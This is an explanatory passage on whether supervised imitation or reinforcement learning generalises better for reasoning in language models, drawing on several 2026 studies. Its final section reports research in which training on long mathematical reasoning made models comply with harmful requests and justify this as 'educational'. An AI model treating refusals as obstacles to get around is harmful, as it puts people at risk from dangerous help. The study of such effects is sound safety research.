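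Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that earlier comparisons with reinforcement learning gave imitation too little data. In their set-up, reinforcement learning lets the model try each problem eight times, while imitation usually gets one correct solution per problem. Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on 12 other reasoning tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitation did worse with one solution per problem, but almost as well when given about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had found. It did about equally well when about 98,000 solutions with wrong answers were added, perhaps because many of them contain good steps.

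Larger sets of solutions also include more of the rare methods. A language model sorted the solutions into 138 methods, a few of them very common and most of them rare. Models trained on larger sets used the rare methods more often on questions outside mathematics, and solved more of those questions with them. To explain this, Hou and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer that can solve each problem by K methods. Reinforcement learning rewards every correct method, so the network learns them all about equally. Imitation teaches it the methods that are common in the examples. If the test requires methods that each make up at least 1/log K of the examples, imitation does as well as reinforcement learning, but if each makes up at most 1/K, imitation's accuracy is at most a half. Real models are far more complicated, and the best training set in the experiments also relied on reinforcement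 learning, since 90 percent of its solutions came from a model trained with it.

The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) attributes poor generalisation after imitation to unfavourable training conditions, not to an inherent limit of imitation. It also warns that some methods appeared to beat imitation followed by reinforcement learning only because of bugs in the training software.

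So the claim that imitation leads to memorisation is too general. It holds when answers are short, instructions don't vary, there are few solutions or there is too little training. But the two 2026 experiments don't settle the dispute about altered rules, because a model can get better at science questions and still fail to apply a new definition of speed. Of these studies, only the one with Sokoban and the card game compares improved imitation with reinforcement learning on changed instructions, and it covers two games and two small models.

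### Refusals after reasoning training

Training a model for one skill can weaken its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, imitating long mathematical reasoning made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The trained model often justified helping, for instance by writing that the answer was for educational purposes. A program that searches for such phrases found them in 67.3 percent of its responses, compared with 31.0 percent after training on the same problems without the long reasoning and 6.3 percent before training. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way around obstacles, and that a refusal became one more obstacle. They used base models, which lack the safety training that released models normally get, so the size of the effect may differ in practice.
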